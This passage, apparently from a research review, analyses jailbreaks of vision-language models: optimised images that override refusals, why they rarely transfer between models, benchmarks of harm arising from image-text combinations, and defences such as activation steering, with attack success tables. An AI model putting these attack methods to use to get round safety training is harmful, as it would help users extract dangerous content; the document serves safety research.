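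Here $d$ is how many numbers make up one token's activations, $p$ is the number of bits in each number and $V$ is the vocabulary size. The attack resistance, $\chi$, is how many bits of input an attacker needs to control to fix one bit of output. With $d=512$, $p=16$, $V=50{,}000$ and $\chi=20$, an attacker who controls one input token's activations can dictate about 26 output tokens.

Fort's estimates of $\chi$ stayed between about 16 and 25 across models whose sizes varied by two orders of magnitude. On a model with 70 million parameters, an attacker had to substitute about eight tokens to dictate one output token, but needed to control only 1/24 of one token's activations to do the same. Per bit of input, the two methods were equally effective to within a factor of two. Continuous input therefore seems to help mainly by giving the attacker more bits to control. In a real vision-language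 model, the attacker has less control than in Fort's experiment, because the image encoder and connector may be unable to produce every possible embedding.

### What researchers concluded in 2023

Qi and colleagues paired one optimised image with 40 harmful typed instructions and checked MiniGPT-4's answers by hand. They also searched for a text that would have the same effect as the image.

| Type of harm | Ordinary image | Optimised image | Optimised text |
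|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2 | 78.5 | 58.5 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| Violence and crime | 50.1 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |

*Attack success rates in per cent on MiniGPT-4, from Qi and colleagues, with no limit on how far the image or text could change.*

The search optimised the image only to produce hateful statements about a few groups and about humanity, but the image also made the model more willing to help with crime and disinformation, so it had weakened refusals in general. However, MiniGPT-4 already answered half the requests about violence and crime when given an ordinary picture. The percentages in the last row are less certain than the others because they imply a sample of only three instructions with ten answers each.

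The text search used about 12 times as much computation and still did worse. Qi and colleagues cautioned that nothing in theory guarantees this gap and that better methods of searching text might narrow it.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether they could force a model to produce a toxic phrase. Optimised images succeeded every time on all four open vision-language models they attacked. Text searches succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, a language model with some safety training. The scoring only checked whether the phrase appeared in the answer, so the results show that an attacker can control a model's words, but not that the attacker can get useful help with a harmful task.

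Vicuna's resistance to text attacks was poor evidence that its safety training worked well on text, because the search methods behind the attacks were weak. Carlini and colleagues tested two methods on the older model GPT-2, using cases in which they already knew that a suitable text existed, and the better method succeeded in only 11.1% of them. They conjectured that a stronger search would break text-only models too. The same year, Andy Zou and colleagues published GCG, a text attack that worked on open models and carried over to GPT-4 and Claude 2.

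From these early models, Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training faces a fundamental challenge as models take in more kinds of media, and Carlini and colleagues concluded that training methods which ignore optimised inputs were unlikely to remove the risk. The success of GCG supports Carlini's conclusion for text as well, which suggests that images make an existing weakness easier to exploit.

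### The failure to transfer between models

If optimised images transferred between models as GCG's texts did, an attacker could prepare an image on an open model and use it against a commercial one. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tested for such transfer on more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. They used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and helpful the answers were.

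An optimised image always worked on the model it was made for but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model. For each of three groups of eight models, one image optimised against the whole group worked on all eight members but on no model outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for transfer where it should be easiest, between models with identical starting weights and slightly different training.

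| Image optimised against | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One model | A version trained on the same data plus more | Score rose from about 15% to 40–60% |
| A model after one pass through its training data | The same model after three passes | Score of about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack |
| A model trained in one stage | A version trained in two stages | No transfer |
| Eight close variants | A further close variant | Near the maximum score, except on the two-stage version |

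*From Schaeffer and colleagues. The score on the attacked model itself was about 87.5%.*

The first two rows are the partial exceptions to the negative result. In the second, transfer weakened as training continued past the attacked checkpoint. The two-stage version differed in that its developers first trained only the connector, keeping the language model fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that how image features enter the language model is critical to transfer.

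Qi and colleagues had reported some transfer among their three models. An image made for MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs on InstructBLIP from 34.2% to 57.5%, and on a version of LLaVA from 9.2% to 17.9%. The two results are compatible, because Qi and colleagues measured toxic continuations of provocative text, which a model can produce without answering a harmful request. For each pair of models, they also reported the result from the strongest of several images. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP also share the language model Vicuna.

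Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not claim that transferable images are impossible, and that limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated searches. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) have since claimed better transfer in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. They report that average attack success rose from 40.57% to 71.05% on five open models the images were not optimised against, and from 20.00% to 32.26% on three small commercial models.

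### Why an image might work on one model only

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image has so many adjustable values that many different images can break a given model. The search would then settle on one that depends on that model's peculiarities, and even attacking eight models together would not rule out enough of these images. This would explain why attacking eight models took no longer than attacking one.

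Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose a different reason. Two models can give the same answers while storing information differently inside. Suppose one model computes its output as $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of input $x$ and $w$ is a list of weights. A second model computes the same output from a transformed representation, $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, with matching weights $Q^{\top}w$. Any change to $x$ affects both models equally. But if an attacker adds $\delta$ to the representation, the outputs change by

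$$w\cdot\delta\quad\text{in the first model and}\quad w\cdot Q\delta\quad\text{in the second.}$$

With two coordinates, for instance, the first model's output might be the first coordinate and the second model's output the second coordinate. Adding $(1,0)$ then changes the first output by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the best such attack on the first model changes the second model's output, up or down, by an average of only about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times as much as it changes the first's. For $H=4{,}096$, that is about 1.2%.

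Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the shared input of vision-language models, while an image acts like a change to a model's internal representation. To support this, they optimised texts, without images, against pairs of models and tested them on 14 others. Some texts worked on other models up to 100% of the time, but others failed completely on some models. They also attacked language models through the models' embeddings. These attacks mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models but transferred well between fine-tuned versions of one Llama model, whose representations were nearly aligned.

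In vision-language models, the difference seems to arise in the connector. When Gupta and colleagues applied the change after the connector, directly to the language model's input, it did transfer.

The weak point in this argument is that pixels are as much a shared input as words are. Gupta and colleagues confirmed that optimised pixels transfer between image classifiers, using ten networks that differed only in their random starting point. Treating images as internal changes is therefore an interpretation, and it holds only if the connector processes unusual pixels very differently in each model. Gupta and colleagues tested only vision-language models with a separate image encoder and connector. In 2024, Rando and colleagues had also failed to find transfer between Chameleon models, which use early fusion instead of a connector, so the connector cannot fully explain why these attacks fail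 to transfer.

### Mismatched generalisation and the missing ability

Wang and colleagues class optimised images under mismatched generalisation, but their definition limits it to inputs "within the broad pretraining corpus". Such images are almost certainly absent from the data used to train the model's vision, as well as from the safety data.

Encoded text got past GPT-4's refusals because GPT-4 could decode it. An optimised image contains no message to decode, and its effect doesn't depend on any ability that training was meant to give the model.

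Mismatched generalisation can fit these attacks by definition, but it then makes a prediction that fails. On this account, the model can answer the harmful typed request, and safety training has not covered that request combined with a strange image. An image that is strange to one model is just as strange to another, so it should weaken refusals in both. Random noise should also weaken refusals, yet in VISAFE-EVAL the stronger models kept refusing harmful typed requests that came with it.

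The image lost most of its effect on later checkpoints, after the model had trained for longer on the same data. This is even harder to explain by missing safety data, because no refusals had been added and coverage had not improved. The longer training had, however, moved the model's weights away from those the search had exploited.

Peláez-González and colleagues categorise optimised images under lack of robustness. That category fits better, but it does not by itself explain why the failure should be specific to one model.

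### Competing objectives and the forced opening

Competing objectives better explain why a model continues a harmful answer after starting one. Carlini and colleagues found that once a model had begun its answer with harmful words, it went on producing harmful text without further pressure. Alexander Wei and colleagues attributed the effect of a willing opening to this same tendency to continue text. If an optimised image forces such an opening, the tendency could produce the rest of the answer.

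The other half of their account, instruction following, does not apply, because the image contains no instruction. The image raises the probability of the opening directly, and a conflict between objectives does not explain how. That conflict also cannot explain why the image fails to transfer to other models. They have also learned to continue text and follow instructions, so an image that worked through those objectives should work on them too.

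The general loss of refusals in Qi and colleagues' study may have a different cause. An image might push a model's activations along the model's refusal direction, which would weaken many kinds of refusal at once. Other models could represent that direction differently, so the same image might have no effect on them. This explanation would link optimised images to the representation shifts described earlier, but none of these studies measured whether the images move activations in this way. Researchers could check by comparing how far the same image moves activations in the model it was optimised for and in a model that still refuses when shown it.

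### Adversarial robustness as the rival explanation

Researchers have known for over a decade that small, deliberate changes to a picture can make an image classifier give almost any answer. Those classifiers had no safety training and no instructions to follow. One view is that optimised images can overturn refusals in the same way, because of how neural networks respond to continuous input.

Schaeffer and colleagues found a working image for every model they attacked, and the search took about as long whether or not the language model had received safety training. Fort could dictate output without involving refusals. Qi and colleagues also tried a filter that adds noise to a picture and then restores it with an image generator. The filter reduced the share of toxic outputs from 66.0% to between 31.0% and 33.8%, about the same as with an ordinary picture, so the effect depended on fine details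 of the pixels.

The similar search times are weaker evidence than they seem. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that building a vision-language model can erode the safety training of its language model, so the supposedly safer models may have had little safety training left to overcome. A decisive comparison would use models with extensive safety training on images. The robustness explanation also does not account for transfer on its own. By analogy with classifiers, images optimised against one vision-language model should have worked on others, but they mostly did not, and explaining this required a further hypothesis about internal representations.

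Even if robustness is the right explanation, safety training could still help. Carlini and colleagues criticised methods that do not account for optimised inputs, but adversarial training does account for them. Developers search for inputs that break the model and train it to behave properly on them. Fort expected this to change the attack resistance, $\chi$. In the earlier example, doubling $\chi$ to 40 would halve the number of output tokens an attacker could dictate with each input token, from about 26 to 13. That would make an attack harder, but the attacker would still have considerable control, especially as an image supplies many input tokens.

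A model that keeps refusing harmful requests, or detects that an image is manipulating it, does not have to resist every form of control. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend including such detection in any defence. In 2023, Qi and colleagues judged that adversarial training required too much computation for large models. They added that most such methods assume a fixed list of possible answers and only slight changes to the picture, whereas a jailbreaker has no need to keep the changes slight. They also warned that an attacker who knew about their own filter might find a way round it.

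Showing that a model has been fixed requires optimising new images against it. The checkpoint results show that ordinary further training can stop an old image from working, so a defence tested only on old images may look effective without making the model more robust. The same caution applies to textual unlearning, which made LLaVA-1.5 much more resistant to one set of optimised images. That result would be strong evidence for robust safety training if new images optimised against the retrained model also failed.

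## Harm that appears only when an image and a text are combined

An image and a text that are each harmless alone can cause harm when combined. *Compositional Unalignment* gives an example from the SIUO test set, in which someone shows a picture of a fire, says they are extremely cold and asks for the warmest spot to put their hands. A model that recommends the flames has given dangerous advice.

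A sentence from FigStep or a photograph of a weapon contains harmful content that an accurate enough model could detect. In the fire example, neither the image nor the text is harmful by itself. The model has to infer from the two together that the warmest spot is the fire, that the person means to put their hands into it, and that this will burn them. A filter that checks the image and the text separately would pass both, however accurate it was.

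These cases also differ from jailbreaks because the user may mean no harm. The best response is often a warning and a safer suggestion, such as a blanket, so refusal rate alone is a poor measure of how well a model handles them.

### SIUO and its scores

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced the SIUO benchmark, which covers nine areas, including self-harm, privacy and religious belief. Commercial safety filters rated about 95% of its inputs as safe. Such cases are hard to produce automatically. GPT-4o wrote 1,019 questions from 2,000 images, but only 102 passed the checks and human review and were added to the 167 cases that researchers wrote by hand.

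The paper names three abilities that a safe answer requires. Integration combines the image and the text into one situation, knowledge supplies facts and norms, and reasoning predicts what will happen if the user follows the answer. Models that did badly on integration also did badly on the other two.

On the handwritten cases, human judges rated 53.29% of GPT-4V's answers as safe. The median for the other 14 models was 23.65%. These models are now obsolete, but newer open models still fail many of the cases. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports safe rates of 53.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 31.1% for Gemma-3-12B. GPT-4o-mini judged these answers, so the figures for Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4V are only roughly comparable.

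The original paper found that larger models were generally safer. The newer results are mixed. Gemma-3-27B had a higher safe rate (40.1%) than the 12B model, but Qwen3-VL-32B had a lower safe rate (45.5%) than the 8B model. The gap between the two Qwen models is only 13 cases out of 167, which could be chance.

Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026), in *VLSU*, also treat understanding an image and text together as a separate problem from judging each part. Promptfoo's *VLSU Plugin*, a page about a testing tool that uses their dataset, summarises the results. Models often scored above 90% when judging one part alone but only 20% to 55% when reasoning about both. In 34% of the errors, the model had judged both parts correctly. Failure to combine the parts is the clearest explanation for those errors, but the other two-thirds involved a mistake about at least one part.

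### When the text gives away the picture

A test of combined harm fails if the text alone reveals the danger. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, call this visual safety information leakage. Suppose a judge $J$ labels an image $I$ and a text $T$ as unsafe together. The pair has leakage if the judge gives the same label to the text alone:

$$J(T,I)=J(T)=\text{unsafe}$$

Hu and colleagues used a version of Llama Guard that accepts images to check whether the text in four existing benchmarks was unsafe without the images. On JailbreakV, for example, it labelled 65.36% of the image-text pairs unsafe, and it labelled 65.00% unsafe both as pairs and as text alone. The gap between these two figures was below one percentage point on all four benchmarks. A judge that mostly ignored images would give the same result, so this check alone does not prove that the text contained all the danger.

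Their training experiment is better evidence. They compared safety training on text alone with training on images and text, first on existing benchmarks and then on VLSBench, their own set of 2,241 image-text pairs. They built VLSBench by having models write harmful questions about pictures and then reword them until the text no longer revealed the risk.

| Model and supervised training | SafeBench | VLSBench |
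|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 50.61 | 6.60 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, text only | 96.40 | 13.99 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, images and text | 99.20 | 21.26 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 87.20 | 13.77 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, text only | 98.80 | 67.42 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, images and text | 100.00 | 78.39 |

*Safe answers in per cent, from Hu and colleagues. SafeBench is the set of requests published with FigStep. Answers with an adequate warning count as safe on VLSBench.*

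Text-only training seemed almost sufficient on SafeBench, but training with images had a clear advantage on VLSBench. Hu and colleagues conclude that leakage had made text-only training look better than it was.

Results on VLSBench also show that text-only training can help a great deal even when the text doesn't reveal the harmful content of the image. It raised Qwen2-VL's score by 54 points, compared with 65 for training with images. On LLaVA-1.5, it produced half the gain of training with images. Qwen2-VL may have been better at representing images in a way that let it apply its text safety training. The two kinds of training also used different data, so images may not explain the whole difference.

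Some of the gain may have come with a loss of general ability. Qwen2-VL's score on MM-Vet, a test of ordinary visual tasks, fell from 53.76 to 46.51 after text-only training and to 30.27 after training with images. Testing the trained models on matched harmless questions about VLSBench's pictures would show whether they had learned to judge danger or had become more cautious about everything.

VLSBench also covers more than combined harm in the strict sense. SIUO requires both the image and the text to be harmless, but many VLSBench pictures show drugs, guns or other risky subjects, and only the text is reliably harmless. A model could therefore do well on VLSBench by learning to be careful with certain objects, which would not help it when the picture shows a fire or a rooftop view.

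### What leakage means for the multimodal safety gap

Leakage, where the typed text gives away the harm without the image, probably makes the multimodal safety gap look smaller than it is, because a model that refuses based on the text alone is still counted as having handled the image. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in refusals in MMAligner's paired test, since any harmful wording left in the image version would have made refusal easier.

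Leakage is a more serious problem for claims that text-only training closes the gap. Chakraborty and colleagues' textual unlearning did well on a set of attacks drawn from JailbreakV, one of the benchmarks where Hu and colleagues found leakage. But it also worked on Jailbreak in Pieces, where the text is generic, so leakage does not easily explain that result.

Hu and colleagues found a different problem with unlearning. In their run, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave safe answers to 99.80% of SafeBench requests after unlearning, but it scored zero on MM-Vet because it produced repetitive text. A model that cannot answer any question will look very safe on a test made only of harmful ones. Chakraborty and colleagues had reported that ordinary abilities survived unlearning, so the two runs may have differed in how strongly they changed the model.

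Whether FigStep leaks the risk depends on which text accompanies its images. Hu and colleagues found that more than half of the texts in SafeBench, FigStep's dataset, were unsafe on their own. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* instead lists FigStep as having safe text, because its typed instruction is harmless.

Text alone can also reveal the label on newer benchmarks. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) tested 14 open models on six benchmarks that label situations safe or unsafe. They measured how often a model gave a random unsafe case a higher risk score than a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance. On HoliSafe, the median model scored 0.83 with only the request and about 0.80 with both the request and the image.

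In one part of another benchmark, MSSBench, unsafe images tended to be larger than safe ones, and a rule based only on image size labelled 82.3% of cases correctly. Models may not have used this cue, but a high score on that part does not necessarily show that a model understood the scene.

The best control is a text-only version of the prompt that describes the same danger. *MSTS* (2025) made this comparison with a set of 400 unsafe prompts and found that two models misunderstood the versions with images more often and also answered them unsafely more often. Poor comprehension may therefore explain some of the safety gap. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), however, reports that stronger models in conversations of several turns were more cautious when the picture showed the risk than when the text described it.

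### Failures on pictures that newer models can read

Xiao and colleagues use "cross-modal safety drift" for cases in which an image makes a harmless text request unsafe by changing its meaning. The term covers both pictures that are dangerous on their own and harm that appears only when image and text are combined. In a pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the text expressed the harm, but to only 53.3% when the image supplied it.

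That 45-point gap may be larger than usual. In the same study's HoliSafe results, the model refused 66.8% of harmful typed requests paired with a harmless picture and 43.3% of requests that were harmful only when the text and picture were combined, a gap of 23.5 points. HoliSafe's scoring looked for refusal phrases, so it could count an adequate warning as a failure.

To see what went wrong, Xiao and colleagues read 100 of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures on VLSBench and 100 on SIUO. They sorted them into two patterns:

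- In 37%, the answer showed no sign that the model had noticed the risk in the picture. One user asked how to invite a friend to play a piano duet with both hands, and the model wrote the invitation although the photograph showed that the friend had one arm.
- In 63%, the model responded to the relevant content but missed what it implied. Shown a huge number of burgers, it wrote a cheerful slogan for someone planning to eat them all in 24 hours.

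The second pattern is easy to confuse with recognising harm but failing to refuse. The model recognised the burgers, but its slogan gives no evidence that it recognised the danger of eating them. Omitting a detail is also weak evidence that the model missed it. The model may have noticed the friend's missing arm but not used the information.

Xiao and colleagues compared activations for 300 images from MM-SafetyBench, pairing each with an openly harmful question and a harmlessly worded version of the same question. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the two versions were close together along a direction meant to capture meaning but far apart along the refusal direction. Since the image stayed the same, the wording must have caused the difference. This supports the claim that openly harmful words trigger refusal more strongly than a picture does. However, the images came from a benchmark of harmful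 requests, so the result may not apply to harm that appears only when an image and a text are combined.

They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. In the layers most closely linked to refusal, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention given to text tokens. In failed requests with harmful pictures, the harmful parts received 2.98% of the attention given to image tokens.

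These percentages are not directly comparable, because an image can contain many more tokens than a short question. Suppose harmful words made up 10% of the text tokens and a harmful object made up 1% of the image tokens. The words would receive 1.6 times their proportionate share of attention, and the object three times its share. Showing that models neglect dangerous objects would require correcting for how much of the input those objects occupy.

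### Transferring the response to harmful text

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the model's response to harmful text could help it refuse risky image requests. They took the average activations for harmful text that the model refused and subtracted the average for risky image requests that it answered. Adding this difference to the model's activations made refusal more likely. In some middle layers, just before those most closely linked to refusal, the effect was much larger for risky requests than for harmless ones.

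Like Guo and colleagues' result with drift, this suggests that the model still had some information about the risk. But the risky requests came from VLSBench and the harmless ones from MM-Vet, so the model may have responded to other differences between the two sets.

Their method, SRT, adjusts this difference to reduce its effect on harmless requests, then adds it whenever the model runs, without changing the model's weights.

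| Model | SIUO | VLSBench | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.70 → 19.76 | 34.09 → 1.47 | 28.6 → 8.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.86 → 23.35 | 69.43 → 2.96 | 31.8 → 1.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 61.67 → 41.31 | 76.42 → 15.54 | 43.0 → 19.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.05 → 31.13 | 89.15 → 11.70 | 42.8 → 1.4 |

*Unsafe answers or successful attacks in per cent, before and after SRT, from Xiao and colleagues.*

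SRT used 300 VLSBench examples, so SIUO is the more independent test. The smaller gains on SIUO suggest that harm from combining an image and a text is harder to correct than harm from a dangerous picture. Still, a correction based on VLSBench removed more than half of the unsafe SIUO answers for three of the four models.

More refusals cannot explain all of this improvement, because the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's SIUO answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.18% to 69.88%. Scores on general tests also changed little, although SRT used one of them, MM-Vet, as its source of harmless requests. The main results do not include harmless questions about risky-looking pictures, where over-refusal is most likely.

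Some safe answers were still poor. In the piano example, the corrected model refused to help with the invitation and mistakenly called a missing limb "hemiplegia", which means paralysis of one side of the body.

### How well the two explanations fit

Competing objectives explain little about combined harm. The user adds no pressure to comply, and often there is no forbidden request to refuse. Every model has some tendency to answer, but this need not conflict with warning the user about the fire. Someone who wants warm hands is better served by an answer that keeps them from getting burned, so helpfulness and safety favour the same response.

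Helpfulness and safety may still conflict when a user wants something that would be unsafe to provide, such as the slogan for the burger challenge. Even then, the model must detect the danger before the two objectives can compete.

Whether a failure counts as mismatched generalisation depends on what the model can infer. GPT-4 could decode the encoded requests that got past its refusals. With combined harm, the model may be able to describe the picture and answer the question but not work out what will happen when someone follows the advice. In that case, it lacks part of the ability. The failure counts as mismatched generalisation only if the missing inference is treated as missing safety training, and that makes the explanation very broad.

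One way to tell these cases apart is to ask a model directly whether a situation is safe. Barrios and Barrios describe a user who asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains. In one picture the photographer is above a rail yard, and in the other they are standing on the track. When the prompt asked for a safety judgement, LFM2.5-VL-3B gave the label "unsafe" a probability of 1.8% for the first picture and 70.4% for the second. When the user asked only for camera settings, the model explained shutter speeds and did not mention the track.

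That model could make the inference but did not use it in an ordinary answer. This fits mismatched generalisation well, because the model's safety behaviour did not extend to a situation that its abilities covered. On the five benchmarks that pair safe cases with unsafe ones, most of the 14 models were also better at picking the riskier case in a pair than at labelling each case correctly. Some of that gap is expected, because choosing between two cases is easier than judging one, but on most of these benchmarks many models showed a larger gap than this would predict.

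Other failures look more like a lack of ability. On simulated household scenes from MSSBench where the safe and unsafe versions had the same request, every model's judgements stayed near chance. More refusal examples would not help these models unless the examples also taught them to interpret the scene.

*Compositional Unalignment* found that detecting combined harm and refusing it are separable inside a model, as the dispute over explicit harm had suggested, so training may have to improve both. Training on the paper's 1,400 pairs produced large gains on SIUO. This suggests that the models already had many of the necessary abilities, although the pairs may also have taught them which combinations to avoid.

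### Whether better reasoning closes the gap

If the problem is a missing inference, models that reason before answering should do better. The evidence so far is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' early tests, LLaVA-CoT, which writes out its reasoning, gave safe answers to 12.27% of VLSBench requests, compared with 26.29% for the Llama model it was built on. The training that added reasoning may also have weakened the model's safety.

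*DeepSight* (2026) found that reasoning models had an average safety rate of 56.33% on multimodal tests, compared with 53.83% for other models, but that the two groups barely differed on text. Because the groups contain different models, the 2.5-point gap could easily reflect other differences in training.

Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is a better test, and the results are less encouraging. *MME-Safety* (2026) found that written reasoning consistently made harmful answers more frequent and more severe. The final answers were also more harmful than the reasoning itself. *CSR-Bench* (2026) reports a lower safety score for Qwen3-VL with reasoning than without. In VISAFE-EVAL, the thinking version of Qwen3.5-9B refused far fewer harmful scenes than the ordinary version.

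*MME-Safety* attributes the decline to models prioritising task completion. That would be a form of competing objectives, arising from the reasoning process instead of the user's wording. But these benchmarks include several kinds of harmful request, so the decline may not apply to innocent questions where a model needs to infer that an accident could happen.

In *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identify cases that a model may be unable to settle by reasoning. Their example is a picture of bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner, which release toxic chlorine gas when mixed. A model can infer the danger if a user asks to follow instructions that call for both products. But if the user only asks to follow the instructions on the labels, the model cannot know whether they plan to use one product or both.

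Cai and colleagues trained models to ask a question in such cases. With Qwen2.5-VL, their method had an average safety score of 82.77, compared with 76.18 for an earlier method that trained only the reasoning steps. Refusals of harmless requests on MOSSBench fell from 38.4% to 19.7%. The new method also changed the training data and rewards, so the questions may not account for the whole improvement.

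A model does not always need to ask a question, since it could warn the user never to mix the two products. But the example shows that longer reasoning has limits, because the model may reason correctly from a wrong assumption about what the user intends. A direct test would give the same model pairs of safe and dangerous scenes with identical requests, run it with reasoning on and off, and count how often it warns about each kind of scene. Barrios and Barrios used such pairs but kept reasoning off.

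## Evidence from commercial models

Developers of commercial models publish safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. They know what safety data they used and can test a model with its filters switched off, which outside researchers usually cannot do. They could therefore measure the multimodal safety gap well by giving a model the same harmful requests as text and as images and publishing both sets of results. OpenAI publishes results for image tests without the matching text results. Outside researchers have compared the two and found that models respond less safely to images for some kinds of request and to text for others.

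### The GPT-4V card

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that the company used images in safety training for GPT-4V, a now obsolete version of GPT-4 that accepts image inputs. OpenAI took harmful requests from its text safety data, replaced some of the words with pictures, and trained the model to refuse the resulting requests. We therefore can't assume that commercial models fail on images because their safety data contain no images.

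After this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. OpenAI had text-only versions of similar requests, but it did not compare the 97.2% with a refusal rate for them. It also built some of its tests by the same method of replacing words with pictures, so the result may overstate how well refusals carried over to other kinds of image.

OpenAI found that GPT-4V refused harmful typed requests as reliably as the text-only GPT-4. Adding images had not weakened refusals in text, whereas visual instruction tuning weakened them in LLaVA. But this does not show whether GPT-4V refused harmful requests in images as reliably as typed ones.

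Outside testers found that GPT-4V usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but sometimes wrote praise for hate figures shown in a picture without a name. Lesser-known names also got past the model. It may simply have failed to recognise obscure groups, whether in text or in a picture.

### Image tests in the 2026 cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an image test made up of disallowed requests that combine text and an image. The score is the share of outputs that do not break OpenAI's policies. A separate text benchmark uses difficult conversations drawn from real use. The two tests have four subjects in common.

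| Subject | GPT-5.1, text | GPT-5.1, image and text | GPT-5.6 Sol, text | GPT-5.6 Sol, image and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 80.8 | 98.1 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| Extremism | 100.0 | 98.4 | 96.2 | 97.5 |
| Self-harm | 92.6 | 98.4 | 94.5 | 98.9 |
| Sexual content | 93.3 | 99.9 | 94.8 | 98.6 |

*Outputs that did not break policy, in per cent, from OpenAI. The text and image tests use different requests.*

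The card's text and image scores are not directly comparable, because OpenAI built the text benchmark around cases that its existing models handled badly. GPT-5.1's score on hate is 17 points better with images than with text, but that difference does not show that images made the model safer. The card gives no rate for the image requests in text form, so its results cannot be used to measure the multimodal safety gap in either direction.

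The image test also lacks the text benchmark's categories for violent and non-violent illicit behaviour, which cover much of what jailbreak researchers study. OpenAI also had GPT-5.6 Sol write new replies to past ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often the model would break OpenAI's policies in everyday use, but it excluded conversations with images or other media.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the image test. OpenAI reports that Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol and that its lower score on hate was not a statistically significant drop. Sol had already scored between 97.5% and 99.9%, so the test could show little further improvement. The card's jailbreak tests are harder, but OpenAI divides the fixed set by subject (biology, violence and cybersecurity) rather than by medium.

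The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 likewise compares harmless responses by subject and length of conversation. On single requests, the model's rate of harmless responses was slightly lower than Claude Opus 5's, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. An overall rate like this cannot show whether an image made a refusal less likely.

Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI announced two in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 under 9 November 2026.

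Outside tests suggest that a model's high score on standard requests is a poor guide to how safely it handles disguised ones. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that every model it tested became much less safe under adversarial testing, both with text alone and with images and text. On standard image-and-text benchmarks, GPT-5.2 did best, with 92.14% safe answers. The models did well on SIUO, where the harm comes from combining the image and the text, but scores fell as low as 44% on memes whose harm depends on cultural knowledge. The image tests again used different requests from the text tests, so the report shows where models struggle with images but doesn't measure how much the images added to the difficulty.

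### Matched rates for text and images

In their paired test, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash refused less often when the harmful content was in an image rather than in text. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) compared disguised requests in text and in images on six recent models, four of them commercial. The requests came from HarmBench and fell into three classes: encoded requests, requests whose harmful part is implied only by context, and requests whose harmful part is the answer to a riddle.

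| Model | Encoded: text | Encoded: image | Context: text | Context: image (two versions) | Riddle: text | Riddle: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 | 40.9 | 8.1 | 4.1, 12.9 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 16.9 | 11.5, 14.4 | 24.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 97.5 | 58.8 | 52.0, 32.8 | 67.9 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 | 14.5 | 19.0 | 45.6, 48.6 | – | 6.3 |
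| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 | 87.4 | 39.0 | 41.1, 58.1 | 62.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 86.2 | 29.5 | 35.6, 51.5 | 51.6 | 29.6 |

*Attack success rates in per cent, from Azulay and colleagues. A success means that at least one of several attempts got a fully harmful answer.*

Judging by the percentages, there were 159 encoded requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered about 65 of them as images and 17 as text, a difference far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.2 answered about 13 as images and 9 as text, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 23 as images and 24 as text.

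Counting the best of five attempts also makes the gap between images and text look larger in percentage points. On a single attempt against Claude Haiku 4.5, the success rate was 15.1% for images and 4.4% for text. The image version still succeeded more than three times as often, but most attempts failed in both formats.

For riddles, by contrast, text succeeded more often than images on all five models for which both figures are available, by 11 to 26 points. On Claude Haiku 4.5, images succeeded almost four times as often as text for encoded requests, while text succeeded almost three times as often as images for riddles. A single figure for that model's multimodal safety gap would therefore depend on how many requests of each class the test included.

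Gemini 3.1 Pro responded similarly to encoded text and encoded images, but in the context class, where the context implied the harm, images more than doubled its rate of harmful answers. Gemini 3 Flash answered more of the context-class requests when they were presented as text. Models from the same developer can therefore differ in which medium is weaker.

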